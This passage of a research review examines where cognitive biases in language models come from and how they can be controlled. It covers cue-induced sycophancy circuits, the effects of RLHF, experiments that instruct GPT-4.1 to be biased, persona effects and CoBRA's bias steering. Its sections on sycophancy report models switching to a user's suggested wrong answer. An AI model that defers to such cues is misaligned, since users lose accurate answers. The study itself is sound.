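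LoRA may also make pretraining look more important than it is, because it limits how much tuning can change a model. Flan and Tulu-2 are general-purpose datasets, so swapping them is weak evidence about training aimed at a particular bias. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) tested more targeted training. It reports that fine-tuning on examples and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, both reliably gave models a chosen attitude to risk. Later training can therefore change such tendencies after pretraining.

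### Evidence from inside the models

The best evidence that a bias can exist before tuning comes from research on cues, which are hints in a prompt that point to a wrong answer without giving real evidence for it. For example, a user might add "I think the answer is B" to a question whose answer is C. Answering B because of this hint is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. It resembles anchoring because in both cases an uninformative suggestion shifts the answer towards it.

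In July 2026, this research seemed to point towards tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained and tuned models from five families on seven kinds of cue, counting how often a cue turned a right answer into the wrong one it suggested. In four families, the pretrained model made fewer than 4% as many of these switches as its tuned counterpart. In OLMo-2, which has public checkpoints from different stages of training, the rate rose from 5.3% after pretraining to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, the instruction-tuning stage.

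By October, three of the same researchers had found a flaw in this kind of comparison. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) explain in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that most pretrained models rarely answer correctly when a question comes in chat format, with markers for the user's and assistant's turns. A cue can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one if the model was already wrong without it. In plain text, which both pretrained and instruction-tuned models can read, the pretrained models often followed cues. Tuning significantly reduced cue-following in four of six models and raised it in one, OLMo-2, from 33% to 43%. The 2024 study by Itzhak and colleagues gave its pretrained models plain text, so it doesn't have this particular flaw.

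The October study also traced cue-following to specific attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of the text. In three of the five models tested this way, eight heads accounted for most of the effect. Resetting their outputs to what they would have been without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the switches, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. When the researchers copied the key heads' weights from the pretrained model into the tuned one, the tuned model's behaviour barely changed, which suggests that tuning had not built cue-following into those heads.

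An experiment with very little training makes it hard to attribute cue-following to the instruction data. The researchers tuned pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. In chat format, it followed cues at least as often as a model tuned on 939,000 examples. Even without tuning, placing eight ordinary chat turns before the question raised the pretrained model's rate of following cues from 22% to 69% on questions where a tuned model had followed them. The same text without the chat roles did not. The pretrained model could already follow cues, and learning or seeing the assistant format was enough to make it do so in a chat.

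This comes close to demonstrating latent bias, but only for one family of biases in multiple-choice questions. The same heads contributed only modestly to sycophancy in free-form answers, and the study did not test the certainty effect, framing or belief bias.

Social stereotypes also appear early in training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints by comparing the probabilities each one assigned to a stereotyped sentence and its opposite. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, most of the rise in bias came in the first 7% of pretraining, and the overall level then stayed roughly stable through all later stages. This method doesn't require instruction-following, so it works the same way on pretrained and tuned models. But a stereotype can be as simple as two words that often occur together, whereas the certainty effect requires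 a model to compare two gambles, so the timing may well be different for the biases that Itzhak and colleagues studied.

### What preference training adds

None of the cross-tuning experiments isolated RLHF, even though the largest certainty score in the 2024 study came from a model that had gone through it. RLHF usually relies on a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which responses people prefer and then scores the chatbot's responses during training. If the people who rank responses are swayed by framing, the reward model may learn to favour answers with the same bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes this argument and reports that standard RLHF collapses towards biased preferences on two datasets designed to elicit bias. This result shows that RLHF can pick up bias from preference data, but ordinary preference data may contain much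 less of it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how optimising for human preferences can strengthen sycophancy.

But reward models can also inherit leanings from pretraining, because developers usually build them from existing language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference data. The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love and friendship. The pretrained models differed in the same way. Training on roughly 100,000 preference pairs largely removed the gap between Llama and Gemma, but a similar gap with Qwen remained. These are differences in values, not cognitive biases, but they show that a pretrained model's leanings can survive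 preference training and influence the rewards.

The content of the preference data can also matter a lot. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a bias towards harmless options through the training of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. On plain text, the bias stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning, then jumped at the DPO stage, which used ranked chat responses. A related model, OLMo 3 32B Think, went through the same stages, but its DPO data was ranked by reasoning quality, and its bias stayed near the pretrained level.

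Reinforcement learning can strengthen a bias without any human preferences. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, the models' final training stage rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after this stage, and the effect of cues grew in 12 of 13 tests. A rise in bias after "RLHF" may therefore come from the human feedback or from the reinforcement learning itself. Cross-tuning with preference data would help to separate these causes. Researchers could put two pretrained models through the same reinforcement learning with different sets of human rankings and see whether the biases depend on the rankings.

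## Does telling a model to be biased change its choices?

Telling a model to be biased can change its choices greatly, but it does not always make the model more biased. In the most direct test so far, Pilli and Nallur, whose study includes the road budget task, gave six problems to people and to seven models, and ran each model with and without the instruction. With the instruction, GPT-4.1 became more biased on three problems and less biased on the other three.

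### The human experiment

Pilli and Nallur recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and analysed the choices of 1,648 people. Each person talked to a chatbot, which presented one version of one problem. Three problems tested framing and three tested status quo bias:

- **Risky choice:** This is the tunnel problem, worded in lives saved or in deaths. The alternative to the certain outcome is a one-in-four chance of saving everyone.
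- **Attribute framing:** A restaurant rated 6/10 is closer than one rated 7/10. The distances are either in miles or in minutes by bus.
- **Goal framing:** The choice is between a car and public transport for a 10-mile trip, with or without a note about how much carbon dioxide public transport saves.
- **Budget allocation:** This is the road safety task described earlier.
- **Investment:** An heir chooses between a moderate-risk company and a high-risk one. The inheritance is either cash or already invested in one of the two.
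- **College jobs:** A teacher chooses between two colleges, either as two new offers or as a present job and an alternative.

Goal framing is a doubtful test of irrationality, because lower emissions are a reason to take public transport. In the college problem, staying put also avoids a move across the country.

The experiment also varied how much mental effort people made before the problem. Some answered simple yes/no questions, for example about their taste in music. Others had to compare four items, each defined by reference to earlier ones, and remember the details of the last. People rated this complex dialogue as much more mentally demanding. Six problems and two kinds of dialogue gave 12 cases to compare with the models.

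People showed a statistically significant bias in six of the 12 cases. It appeared after both dialogues for budget allocation and college jobs, but only after the complex dialogue for risky choice and goal framing. The other six cases may also have involved a bias that went undetected, because each framing group had only about 45 people. For example, the effect of attribute framing after the simple dialogue wasn't significant, but the estimate was slightly larger than the highly significant one in the earlier study that inspired the problem.

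### Three prompts

The models had to answer in the participants' place. Each prompt contained one person's demographic details and the transcript of that person's chat up to the problem. Pilli and Nallur varied the instruction at the start:

1. The minimal prompt stated only that the model was a participant in a research study.
2. The natural prompt called it a human participant and asked for answers as natural as in everyday life.
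3. The order was the instruction, quoted earlier, to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases. It named framing, status quo bias and anchoring, and also told the model to avoid overthinking.

They set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the models gave their most likely answer each time. Differences between answers therefore had to come mainly from the demographic details and transcripts.

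### Reading Cohen's h

Pilli and Nallur measured each bias with Cohen's h. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares choosing the same option in two versions of a problem, then

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

If 90% choose the option in one version and 50% in the other, the two terms are about 2.50 and 1.57, so h is about 0.93. h reaches its maximum of π, about 3.14, when everyone chooses the option in one version and nobody does in the other. By convention, an h of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

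For the framing problems, h compares the two wordings. For the status quo problems, it compares the two mirror-image treatments, such as a current budget of 60/40 versus one of 50/50. h differs in an important way from the bias score defined earlier, which subtracts a neutral control.

The published scores never reach 3.14, even when a model switched completely. They match a common correction that adds half a choice to the count for each option. In the investment problem after the simple dialogue, 58 simulated heirs had money in one company and 54 in the other. If they all kept it there, the corrected shares would be 58.5/59 and 0.5/55, which gives an h of 2.766. The practical maximum in this study is therefore about 2.77.

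### Which biases rose and which fell

These are the results after the simple dialogue:

| Problem | People | GPT-4.1, minimal prompt | GPT-4.1, order | Change with the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choice | 0.205 | 1.770 | 0.690 | −1.080 |
| Attribute framing | 0.291 | 0.648 | 1.170 | +0.522 |
| Goal framing | 0.225 | 2.216 | 0.347 | −1.869 |
| Budget allocation | 0.779 | 1.503 | 2.781 | +1.278 |
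| Investment | 0.082 | 0.147 | 2.766 | +2.619 |
| College jobs | 0.463 | 2.776 | 2.193 | −0.583 |

The instruction moved every score in the same direction after the complex dialogue as it did after the other one. After the complex dialogue, for example, investment rose from 0.009 to 2.758 and risky choice fell from 2.447 to 0.810. The mixed pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in one set of transcripts.

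The rise in the investment problem was close to the largest possible. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), a companion paper, gives enough detail to reconstruct the choices. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.1 chose the moderate-risk company in 111 of 112 cases, regardless of where the money already was. When told to be biased, it left the money where it was in all 112.

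About three quarters of the human participants chose the moderate-risk company, regardless of which company held the inheritance. The choice rates in one table of the companion paper would imply a strong status quo bias, but the two companies are probably swapped in one condition, because the effect size, the regression and the appendix all indicate no clear bias.

With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.1 already stayed at the present college every time, so the instruction to be more susceptible could only lower the college jobs score or leave it unchanged. The fall there is less surprising than the falls in risky choice and goal framing. Those scores were high without the instruction but still had room to rise, and the instruction explicitly mentioned framing.

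A lower score means answers to the two wordings became more alike. One possible reason is that the order pushed GPT-4.1 towards the same "intuitive" option under both wordings, as in the earlier invented example where an order seems to cure a bias. The published framing results don't include the shares needed to check this, but they do show how easily answers to a single wording can change. For people who had the complex dialogue and no emissions note, GPT-4.1 chose public transport all 44 times when it saw only the problem, and the car all 44 times when it saw the minimal prompt, demographic details and full transcript.

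### Did the order make the model more like people?

Pilli and Nallur counted a case as a match if the model and the people both showed a significant bias, or if neither did. GPT-4.1 matched people in nine of the 12 cases (75%) with both the minimal prompt and the natural prompt, and in seven (58%) with the order.

All of the mismatches were false positives, in which the model showed a bias where people did not. Of the six cases in which people showed no significant bias, the model showed a bias in three with the minimal prompt and in five with the order. The order added false positives for investment after both dialogues and for attribute framing after the complex one, and removed one for goal framing after the simple dialogue. The fall from 75% to 58% is thus a net change of two cases, which is weak evidence about agreement with people in general.

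Counting matches also ignores how large the biases were. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.1 counted as matching people on college jobs, although its h was 2.776 and theirs 0.463. Averaging the absolute gaps between the model's scores and the human scores gives a different picture:

| Average gap from people (h) | Minimal prompt | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Framing, six cases | 1.19 | 0.42 |
| Status quo bias, six cases | 0.90 | 2.19 |

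Telling GPT-4.1 to be biased made its choices much more like people's on framing, but much less like people's on status quo bias. The instruction might therefore help researchers simulate people realistically in framing studies but hurt in studies of status quo bias.

Whether overshooting counts as a failure depends on the purpose. Pilli and Nallur wanted to predict what people would choose, so excess bias was an error. But the prompt specified high susceptibility, and people in general are not highly susceptible to every bias. When GPT-4.1 kept every inherited investment, it simulated the participants poorly but followed the prompt. Pilli and Nallur suggest that the model adapted too strongly to the instruction.

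One reported result favours the instruction to be biased. The complex dialogue strengthened risky-choice and goal framing in people, and both also increased in GPT-4.1 when it was given the instruction. Across the six problems, the model's changes correlated with the human changes at 0.77 with the instruction and 0.60 without it. With only six problems, even the higher correlation was not significant at the 5% level.

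There may also be little human effect for a model to reproduce. Pilli and Nallur describe the two human increases as significant, but their margins of error are about half of what the standard formula gives for groups of this size, and neither increase is significant under that formula.

### Simulated people who all agree

GPT-4.1's very high scores partly reflect how little its simulated people differed from one another. People in a human group have different tastes, so a trigger changes only some of their minds. GPT-4.1 often gave the same answer for everyone in a group, so a modest push could switch the whole group at once and raise h to its maximum.

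To test how much the transcripts contributed, Pilli and Nallur replaced people's replies with random text, and the accuracy of GPT-4.1's predictions barely changed. Removing the demographic details also left its agreement with people at 75% under the minimal prompt. The 112 investment answers are therefore closer to one answer repeated many times than to 112 people's independent choices, and significance tests that treat them as independent overstate the evidence.

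The order to be biased did not help GPT-4.1 predict individuals either. In the three status quo problems, the precision of its predictions fell from 0.675 with the minimal prompt to 0.553 with the order. We would expect this if the order mostly made the simulated people follow one rule.

### Choices also moved without a trigger

The neutral versions of the status quo problems show what the order did when there was no present arrangement to favour. The figures below, also reconstructed from the companion paper, give the share of GPT-4.1's answers that chose the 60/40 budget after the simple dialogue:

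| | Present budget is 60/40 | No present budget | Present budget is 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 55% | 2% | 0% |
| Order | 100% | 93% | 0% |

The largest change is in the middle column. When told to be biased, GPT-4.1 chose 60/40 in 56 of 60 cases, up from almost never. Status quo bias cannot explain this, because the text mentioned no current budget. The model may have treated the even split as the sensible answer and avoided it because the prompt asked for irrational judgements, but nobody has tested that explanation.

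This shift makes the bias score depend on which treatment we use. If the target is the 60/40 budget, subtracting the neutral control gives a score of 0.53 with the minimal prompt and 0.07 with the order, so the order appears to have almost removed the bias. If the target is the 50/50 budget, the score rises from 0.02 to 0.93, so the order appears to have created a large bias.

Comparing the two treatments directly avoids this problem. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.1 kept a 60/40 budget 55% of the time, and with the order it always kept the present budget. The order made it favor the status quo more often, and Cohen's h reflects this increase. An experiment with only one of the two treatments could have led to the opposite conclusion.

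The neutral answers also changed in the investment problem, though less. GPT-4.1 always chose the moderate-risk company with the minimal prompt, but did so in only 36 of 51 cases when told to be biased. Telling a model to be biased therefore doesn't just add one bias and leave its other preferences unchanged.

### Other models

GPT-4.1's loss of agreement with people was not typical. The table gives the share of the 12 cases in which each model matched them:

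| Model | Minimal prompt | Natural prompt | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75% | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83% | 75% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 33% | 42% | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 58% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 67% | 58% | 67% |
| Llama 4 | 42% | 58% | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 58% | 67% | 50% |

GPT-5 changed most, from four matches to eight. With the minimal prompt, it reproduced none of the four significant human biases in the status quo problems. It started with too little of this bias, so telling it to be biased could bring it closer to people. GPT-4.1 already reproduced all four, so more status quo bias could only produce false positives.

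People were biased in half of the cases, so a model that always showed a bias, or never did, would match them 50% of the time. A match rate of 67% is only two matches above that baseline.

Equal percentages can also hide a change in behaviour. GPT-5 mini matched people in 67% of cases with the minimal prompt and in 67% with the order. But in the status quo problems, all of the biases it showed with the minimal prompt also appeared in people, compared with only two thirds of those it showed with the order. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 also had a two-thirds figure with the order. A model would get this figure if it showed status quo bias in every case.

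The agreement figures don't show whether framing bias also fell in the other six models. The finding that telling a model to show a bias can reduce that bias therefore comes from GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and may not apply to others.

### A companion paper, not a replication

The companion paper reports that telling GPT models to be biased led them to overestimate status quo bias, but it isn't independent support for these results. It uses the same 1,100 participants, preregistration and dataset as the status quo half of the larger study, and its scores for GPT-4.1 are identical.

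In the companion paper, Pilli and Nallur report the same fall as a drop in precision from 1.00 to 0.67. Precision here is the share of the model's biases that people also showed, so it doesn't count human biases that the model missed. The figures cover only the six status quo cases, in which GPT-4.1 had no false positives with the minimal prompt and two with the order. Those two are the investment cases already counted in the larger study. The two papers describe one experiment on instructed bias, and nobody appears to have repeated it with new participants.

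### What in the order did the work?

The instruction combined at least four requests: to act as a human, to be susceptible to several named biases, to avoid overthinking, and to be intuitive and sometimes irrational. Pilli and Nallur did not test these separately, so their experiment can't show which requests changed the answers.

The natural prompt helps a little because it asks for human answers without naming any bias. It left the investment score near zero, at 0.007 after the simple dialogue, so a request for natural human answers does not explain the jump to 2.766. In the risky-choice problem, however, the framing score fell from 1.770 with the minimal prompt to 1.252 with the natural one and 0.690 with the order. Almost half of that drop appeared with the natural prompt, so some of it may come from the request to answer like a person. The natural prompt and the order word that request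 differently, so the comparison is rough.

The minimal prompt seems to be a fair baseline. GPT-4.1 matched people in 75% of cases when it received only the problem, with no role, personal details or dialogue.

Naming a psychological effect can change a model's behaviour even without telling the model to show it. Bose (2026) tested this in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* using Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. Five scripted participants gave the same wrong answer before the model replied. The system prompt described the task either as an ordinary group task or as a replication of Asch's experiment.

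The open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group in the ordinary version, but followed it 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. In some of these answers, it stated the correct length and then chose the group's answer instead. On a new task of matching strings of symbols, naming the experiment raised conformity from zero to 39.2%. Two Llama models conformed less than 1% of the time in every version.

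The model may have recognised the experiment and reproduced its well-known result, or it may have read the word "conformity" as a hint about what to do. Either way, the names of biases in Pilli and Nallur's instruction could account for some of its effect, at least in models that respond as gpt-oss-120B did. But naming did not strengthen every bias. In Bose's tests of the same model, anchoring did not depend on whether the prompt named it, and the sunk cost effect, which drives escalation of commitment, never appeared.

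A better experiment would vary the parts of the instruction one at a time. One version could name only status quo bias, another only anchoring, and a third could request quick, intuitive answers without naming any bias. None of the six problems tests anchoring, so if an instruction to show anchoring produced as much status quo bias as an instruction to show status quo bias, the models would be responding to a general request for irrationality. An instruction to give unbiased answers would also help show whether any added instruction changes the scores.

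### Prompts that target one bias

Some finance experiments come closer to this by giving a model a description of one kind of investor. In *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, Yee and Koh (2026) wrote six such profiles, including loss-averse, herding-prone and rational investors. They ran each profile 100 times in eight experiments on four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The assets and prices were invented, so the models could not have seen these exact scenarios in training.

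To measure loss aversion, Yee and Koh offered the models an even chance of winning some amount or losing $100. Their human benchmark was a loss aversion of 2.25, which means roughly that a person accepts the bet only if the possible gain is at least $225. The models' baseline values ranged from 1.12 to 1.90, and the value rose to 3.00 with the loss-averse profile. The herding-prone profile raised herding, or following the crowd, to 90%, compared with 65% to 75% in human experiments. These results resemble the overshooting in Pilli and Nallur's status quo problems, but with different models, tasks and biases.

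These results are not quite evidence that the model obeys an instruction to be biased. The loss-averse profile describes an investor who finds losses particularly painful and focuses on protecting capital. That is closer to giving the model a preference than to telling it to make a mistake, and a model that rejects risky bets is acting consistently with the role. The baseline also comes from an instruction, the rational profile, which describes an investor who relies on expected values. The difference between the two profiles therefore combines the effect of asking for loss aversion with the effect of no longer asking for rationality, so it isn't an instruction effect as defined earlier.

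The loss-averse profile also affected anchoring, although none of the six profiles described an anchored investor. It raised the correlation between arbitrary starting values and the models' valuations to 0.67. Yee and Koh count this as successful calibration of anchoring. It could also mean that asking for one bias makes a model more biased in general, or that a cautious investor stays close to whatever number is available.

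Bias prompts may also work less predictably over a long series of decisions. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) gave simulated traders traits such as loss aversion and herding, stored them in the traders' long-term memory and simulated a year of stock trading. In theory, loss-averse traders should stick with their trading style after losses, and herding traders should switch more often when the alternative is more popular. The traders' behaviour only partly fitted the theories.

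## Can a prompt set the strength of a bias or remove it?

A prompt that states a percentage can strengthen or weaken some biases, but unevenly. Prompts meant to remove a bias have worked well against the tendency to pick the first option, but poorly against anchoring and similar errors of judgement. Control over strength matters because a simple instruction can overshoot, as it did for status quo bias when Pilli and Nallur told GPT-4.1 to be highly susceptible. The most detailed attempt at such control is CoBRA, a 2025 toolkit by Liu and colleagues, which the human-computer interaction conference CHI accepted for 2026.

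### The economist persona

People who build social simulations usually describe each simulated person in a short character sketch and rely on the model to infer suitable behaviour. Liu and colleagues first ran a pilot to test whether a sketch could weaken the framing effect. They took a sketch of John Lin, a kindly pharmacy shopkeeper, from an earlier simulation and wrote a second version in which he is a professor of economics. Some research on people suggests that economic expertise reduces framing effects, so the professor should have been less biased. They also ran the test with no sketch.

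The task adapts a problem by Tversky and Kahneman in which a disease threatens to kill 600 people. Program A will save 200 people, and Program B will result in 400 people dying. These outcomes are identical, so a preference for A is a response to its positive wording. (In the original, each group of people saw only one wording and chose between a certain outcome and a gamble.) Four models answered 15 problems of this kind ten times per version. Scores could run from −2, a complete preference for the negative wording, to 2, a complete preference for the positive one:

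| Model | No sketch | Shopkeeper | Economist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Only GPT-4o mini gave the expected result, with an economist much less biased than the shopkeeper or the model without a sketch. In the other three models, the economist was statistically equivalent to the other two conditions. However, the test counted any difference below 0.5 as equivalent, and even GPT-4o mini's economist scored only about 0.3 lower. Given the published spread of the answers, that drop narrowly misses significance at the 5% level. The pilot is good evidence that a profession doesn't reliably set a model's framing bias, but it could easily have missed a modest effect.

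### A bias index from 0 to 4

To control a bias, the toolkit first has to measure it. Liu and colleagues adapted eight classic experiments, two for each of four biases: authority bias, the bandwagon effect (following the majority), confirmation bias and framing. Every question has five possible answers, which earn from 4 points for the most biased to 0 for the least. The index is the model's expected number of points, averaged over $n$ versions of the prompt:

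$$\text{index} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=0}^{4}(4-j)\,P_i(O_j)$$

Here $P_i(O_j)$ is the probability that the model picks answer $O_j$ in version $i$. The worked example has two versions. In the first, the five answers have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, which gives 1.6 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.05 = 2.95 points. In the second, they have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, which gives 3.00 points. The index is the average of the two scores, 2.975.

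A score of 0 means different things in different tests. In the framing tests, it means no bias, because the model sees the two wordings as equivalent. The authority test named after Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments uses experts' claims, such as a geophysicist's claim that the Earth is flat. In that test, 2 is the neutral answer and 0 is complete disagreement, so a model that rejected everything an expert said would score 0, even though blanket distrust is also a bias.

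A researcher who wants a simulated person with a framing index of 2.6 enters that number as the target. The toolkit measures the model's index and adjusts a control setting, repeating both steps until the index matches the target.

### Four kinds of control

Liu and colleagues compared four ways of making that adjustment:

- **Verbal grades** describe the bias in words, from "no authority bias" to "extreme authority bias".
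- **Numerical prompts** use the "Pretend you have" template described earlier, which orders a percentage and defines both ends of the scale.
- **Activation steering** leaves the prompt alone and adds a direction to the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text.
- **Fine-tuning** trains one copy of the model on biased answers and another on answers that resist the bias. The difference between their weights, multiplied by a chosen strength, is then added to the original model.

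Steering needs a direction that corresponds to the bias. To find one, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and three other models write scenarios that invite it, and paired them with extreme answers for and against. They ran each text through the model under three prompts. The first began "Pretend you have" the bias, the second added nothing, and the third began "Pretend you don't have" it. This gave three sets of activations, $h^+$, $h^0$ and $h^-$, from which they calculated two differences at every token:

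$$\Delta_1 = h^+ - h^0 \qquad\qquad \Delta_2 = h^0 - h^-$$

They then computed the bias direction, $v$, using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. To steer the model, they replaced each activation $h$ with $h + \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. They did this in the 15 layers where the direction best separated biased from unbiased contexts. A second version, projection control, also multiplies the change by how strongly the activation lines up with $v$, so unrelated text changes less.

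This direction could partly represent something other than bias. Suppose that any "pretend" prompt shifts the activations by $p$, and that its content adds a further shift of $b$ towards the bias or $-b$ away from it. The differences are then $p + b$ and $-p + b$. Their average is $b$, as intended, but principal component analysis finds the main direction of variation, which can be $p$ if $p$ is large. Steering would then add the general effect of being instructed.

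In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to distinguish biased prompts from unbiased ones. The probes were over 99% accurate, but they had learned to detect a debiasing instruction that appeared only in the unbiased prompts. The researchers then added an instruction of the same form to both sets, recommending a mental shortcut in one and warning against it in the other.

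Behavioural evidence suggests that CoBRA's steering direction captures something about bias. Liu and colleagues tuned the steering for the framing effect on questions about insurance and similar everyday decisions, then tested it on the disease problem with ten personas. For every persona, settings that produced more bias in the first task also tended to produce more in the second, with rank correlations above 0.93.

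### How well each method works

The main comparison used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In the table, the range is the gap, in index points, between the most and least biased behaviour a method produced. A rank correlation of 1 means that every higher setting produced a higher index. The step is the average change from one setting to the next.

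| Method | Range | Rank correlation | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal grades | Under 0.26 | Under 0.7 in most tests | 0.02 |
| Numerical prompts | 2.57 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Steering, simple | 2.10 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Steering, projection | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.86 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

Numerical prompts had the widest range but the least precise control. Going from 0% to 100% in steps of five takes 20 steps, and at 0.18 per step the index would move a total of 3.6. Its range was only 2.57, so it must sometimes have moved backwards as the percentage rose. The order was least reliable on a confirmation bias test in which the model chooses cards to check a rule, where the rank correlation was 0.66.

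Steering was smoother partly because it covered a smaller range, and probably also because its settings were closer together. On the disease problem, projection steering covered 3.92 points in steps averaging 0.16, so it took at least 24 steps. This accounts for only a small part of the gap between 0.07 and 0.18.

The steps between verbal grades were tiny because the verbal prompts had little effect at any grade. In the framing tests, the bias fell and then rose as the grade increased. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of words such as "moderately", which models interpret inconsistently. But the numerical prompts also describe what the bias involves. If a prompt says that 100% means always trusting authority figures, and one of the answers is "I completely agree", the description is almost enough to determine the answer without the number. Testing a verbal prompt with the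 same definitions would show how much the percentages contribute. Model size may matter too, because Pilli and Nallur's instruction contained no numbers and still had large effects on GPT-4.1.

The percentages seem to have some effect of their own. On the Milgram test, the activations moved further along the bias direction as the stated level rose, with a rank correlation above 0.90. Some of the match is expected, because that direction came from prompts that also began with "Pretend".

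Four models available through an API, which gave no access to their activations, received numerical prompts on the Milgram test only. The researchers estimated each probability from ten answers per question:

| Model | Range | Rank correlation | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.76 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Mistral Nemo | 2.44 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
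| GPT-4o mini | 2.32 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| Open models, same test | 1.99 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Claude Sonnet 4 followed the requested order almost perfectly. Its 20 steps of 0.15 add up to its full range of 3.00, so its bias can't have moved in the wrong direction. Gemini's steps add up to 5.4, almost twice its range, which means its bias must have gone up and down a lot.

Even a perfect rank correlation doesn't show that the strength of the bias matched the percentage in the prompt. The correlation would also be 1 if the index rose at every step but stayed near zero up to 90% and then jumped. The steps in Claude's index were quite uneven. Their size changed by an average of 0.13 from one step to the next, almost as much as the average step size. A prompt for 50% may therefore not produce a bias halfway between the extremes.

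The effect of numerical prompts also depended on whether the model gave a rationale before choosing. The researchers compared Mistral 7B's immediate answers with those it gave after writing a short rationale. On an authority test in which the model plays a figure such as a prison guard, none of the numerical settings gave equivalent results in the two modes, while steering did so at every setting.

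Multiple-choice tests may make a bias look easier to control than it is in a realistic simulation. In a more open-ended test, simulated social media users read up to 15 negative posts and then wrote their own. Describing the users as having "no", "little", "some" or "much" bandwagon effect made no consistent difference to how negative their posts became. Steering them to index values between 2.55 and 3.13 had a consistent effect, with higher values making their posts more negative. Liu and colleagues did not report numerical prompts for this task.

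Steering also has limits. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested it on 50 behaviours, including personality traits and impersonations of public figures. As the steering strength increased, the intended trait became more pronounced, then faded. CoBRA keeps the strength within the range where the model still gives valid answers, so its steady results apply only within that range.

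### Personas that imply a bias

A persona can change a bias even if the prompt doesn't name the bias. Bini and colleagues added one sentence to their questions, asking the model to think of itself as a real-world retail investor. Across 12 models, this lowered the share of rational answers to preference questions by 3.9 percentage points but had no significant effect on answers to questions about beliefs.

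Personality descriptions have much larger effects in some models, but not consistent ones. He and Liu (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, gave four models prompts for each of the "Big Five" traits that psychologists use to describe personality. In their anchoring test, an admissions officer decides on one student after seeing the decision on another. The score is the effect of the first student's admission on the second student's chances:

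| Model | No personality | Agreeable | Conscientious | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.24 | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.84 |

Research on people links neuroticism to stronger anchoring. A neurotic personality prompt strengthened anchoring to an extreme degree in Llama 3 8B but slightly weakened it in GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. An agreeable personality prompt tripled anchoring in GPT-4o but reduced it in Llama 3 8B. Other biases hardly changed. The sunk cost effect, for example, stayed close to zero in all four models, whatever personality the prompt assigned.

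He and Liu also tested the opposite of each trait. If a trait's meaning caused a change, its opposite should usually cause a different change. But in GPT-4o, all five traits and all five opposites reduced a small framing effect of −0.063 to within 0.01 of zero. It is more likely that adding any personality description caused the change, whatever it described. The neutral messages in Weerasekara and colleagues' experiment also changed measured bias, though they had no biased content.

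Personas can also bring stereotypes into tasks where they are irrelevant. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) tested the reasoning of models that had been given personas. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on average as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied person. This figure measures lost accuracy rather than bias, but it shows that a prompt can affect judgement far beyond what its author asked for.

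A model given a political persona may show motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards a conclusion one wants to reach. People do this when they support a policy because their party backs it, regardless of the arguments. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) studied how personas of different parties revised their beliefs, and swapped the party label while leaving 12 other personal details unchanged. The swap changed the revision by 0.38 points for personas with the demographic profile of Democrats, but by only 0.13 points for those with the profile of Republicans. The party label and the demographic details therefore each had an effect.

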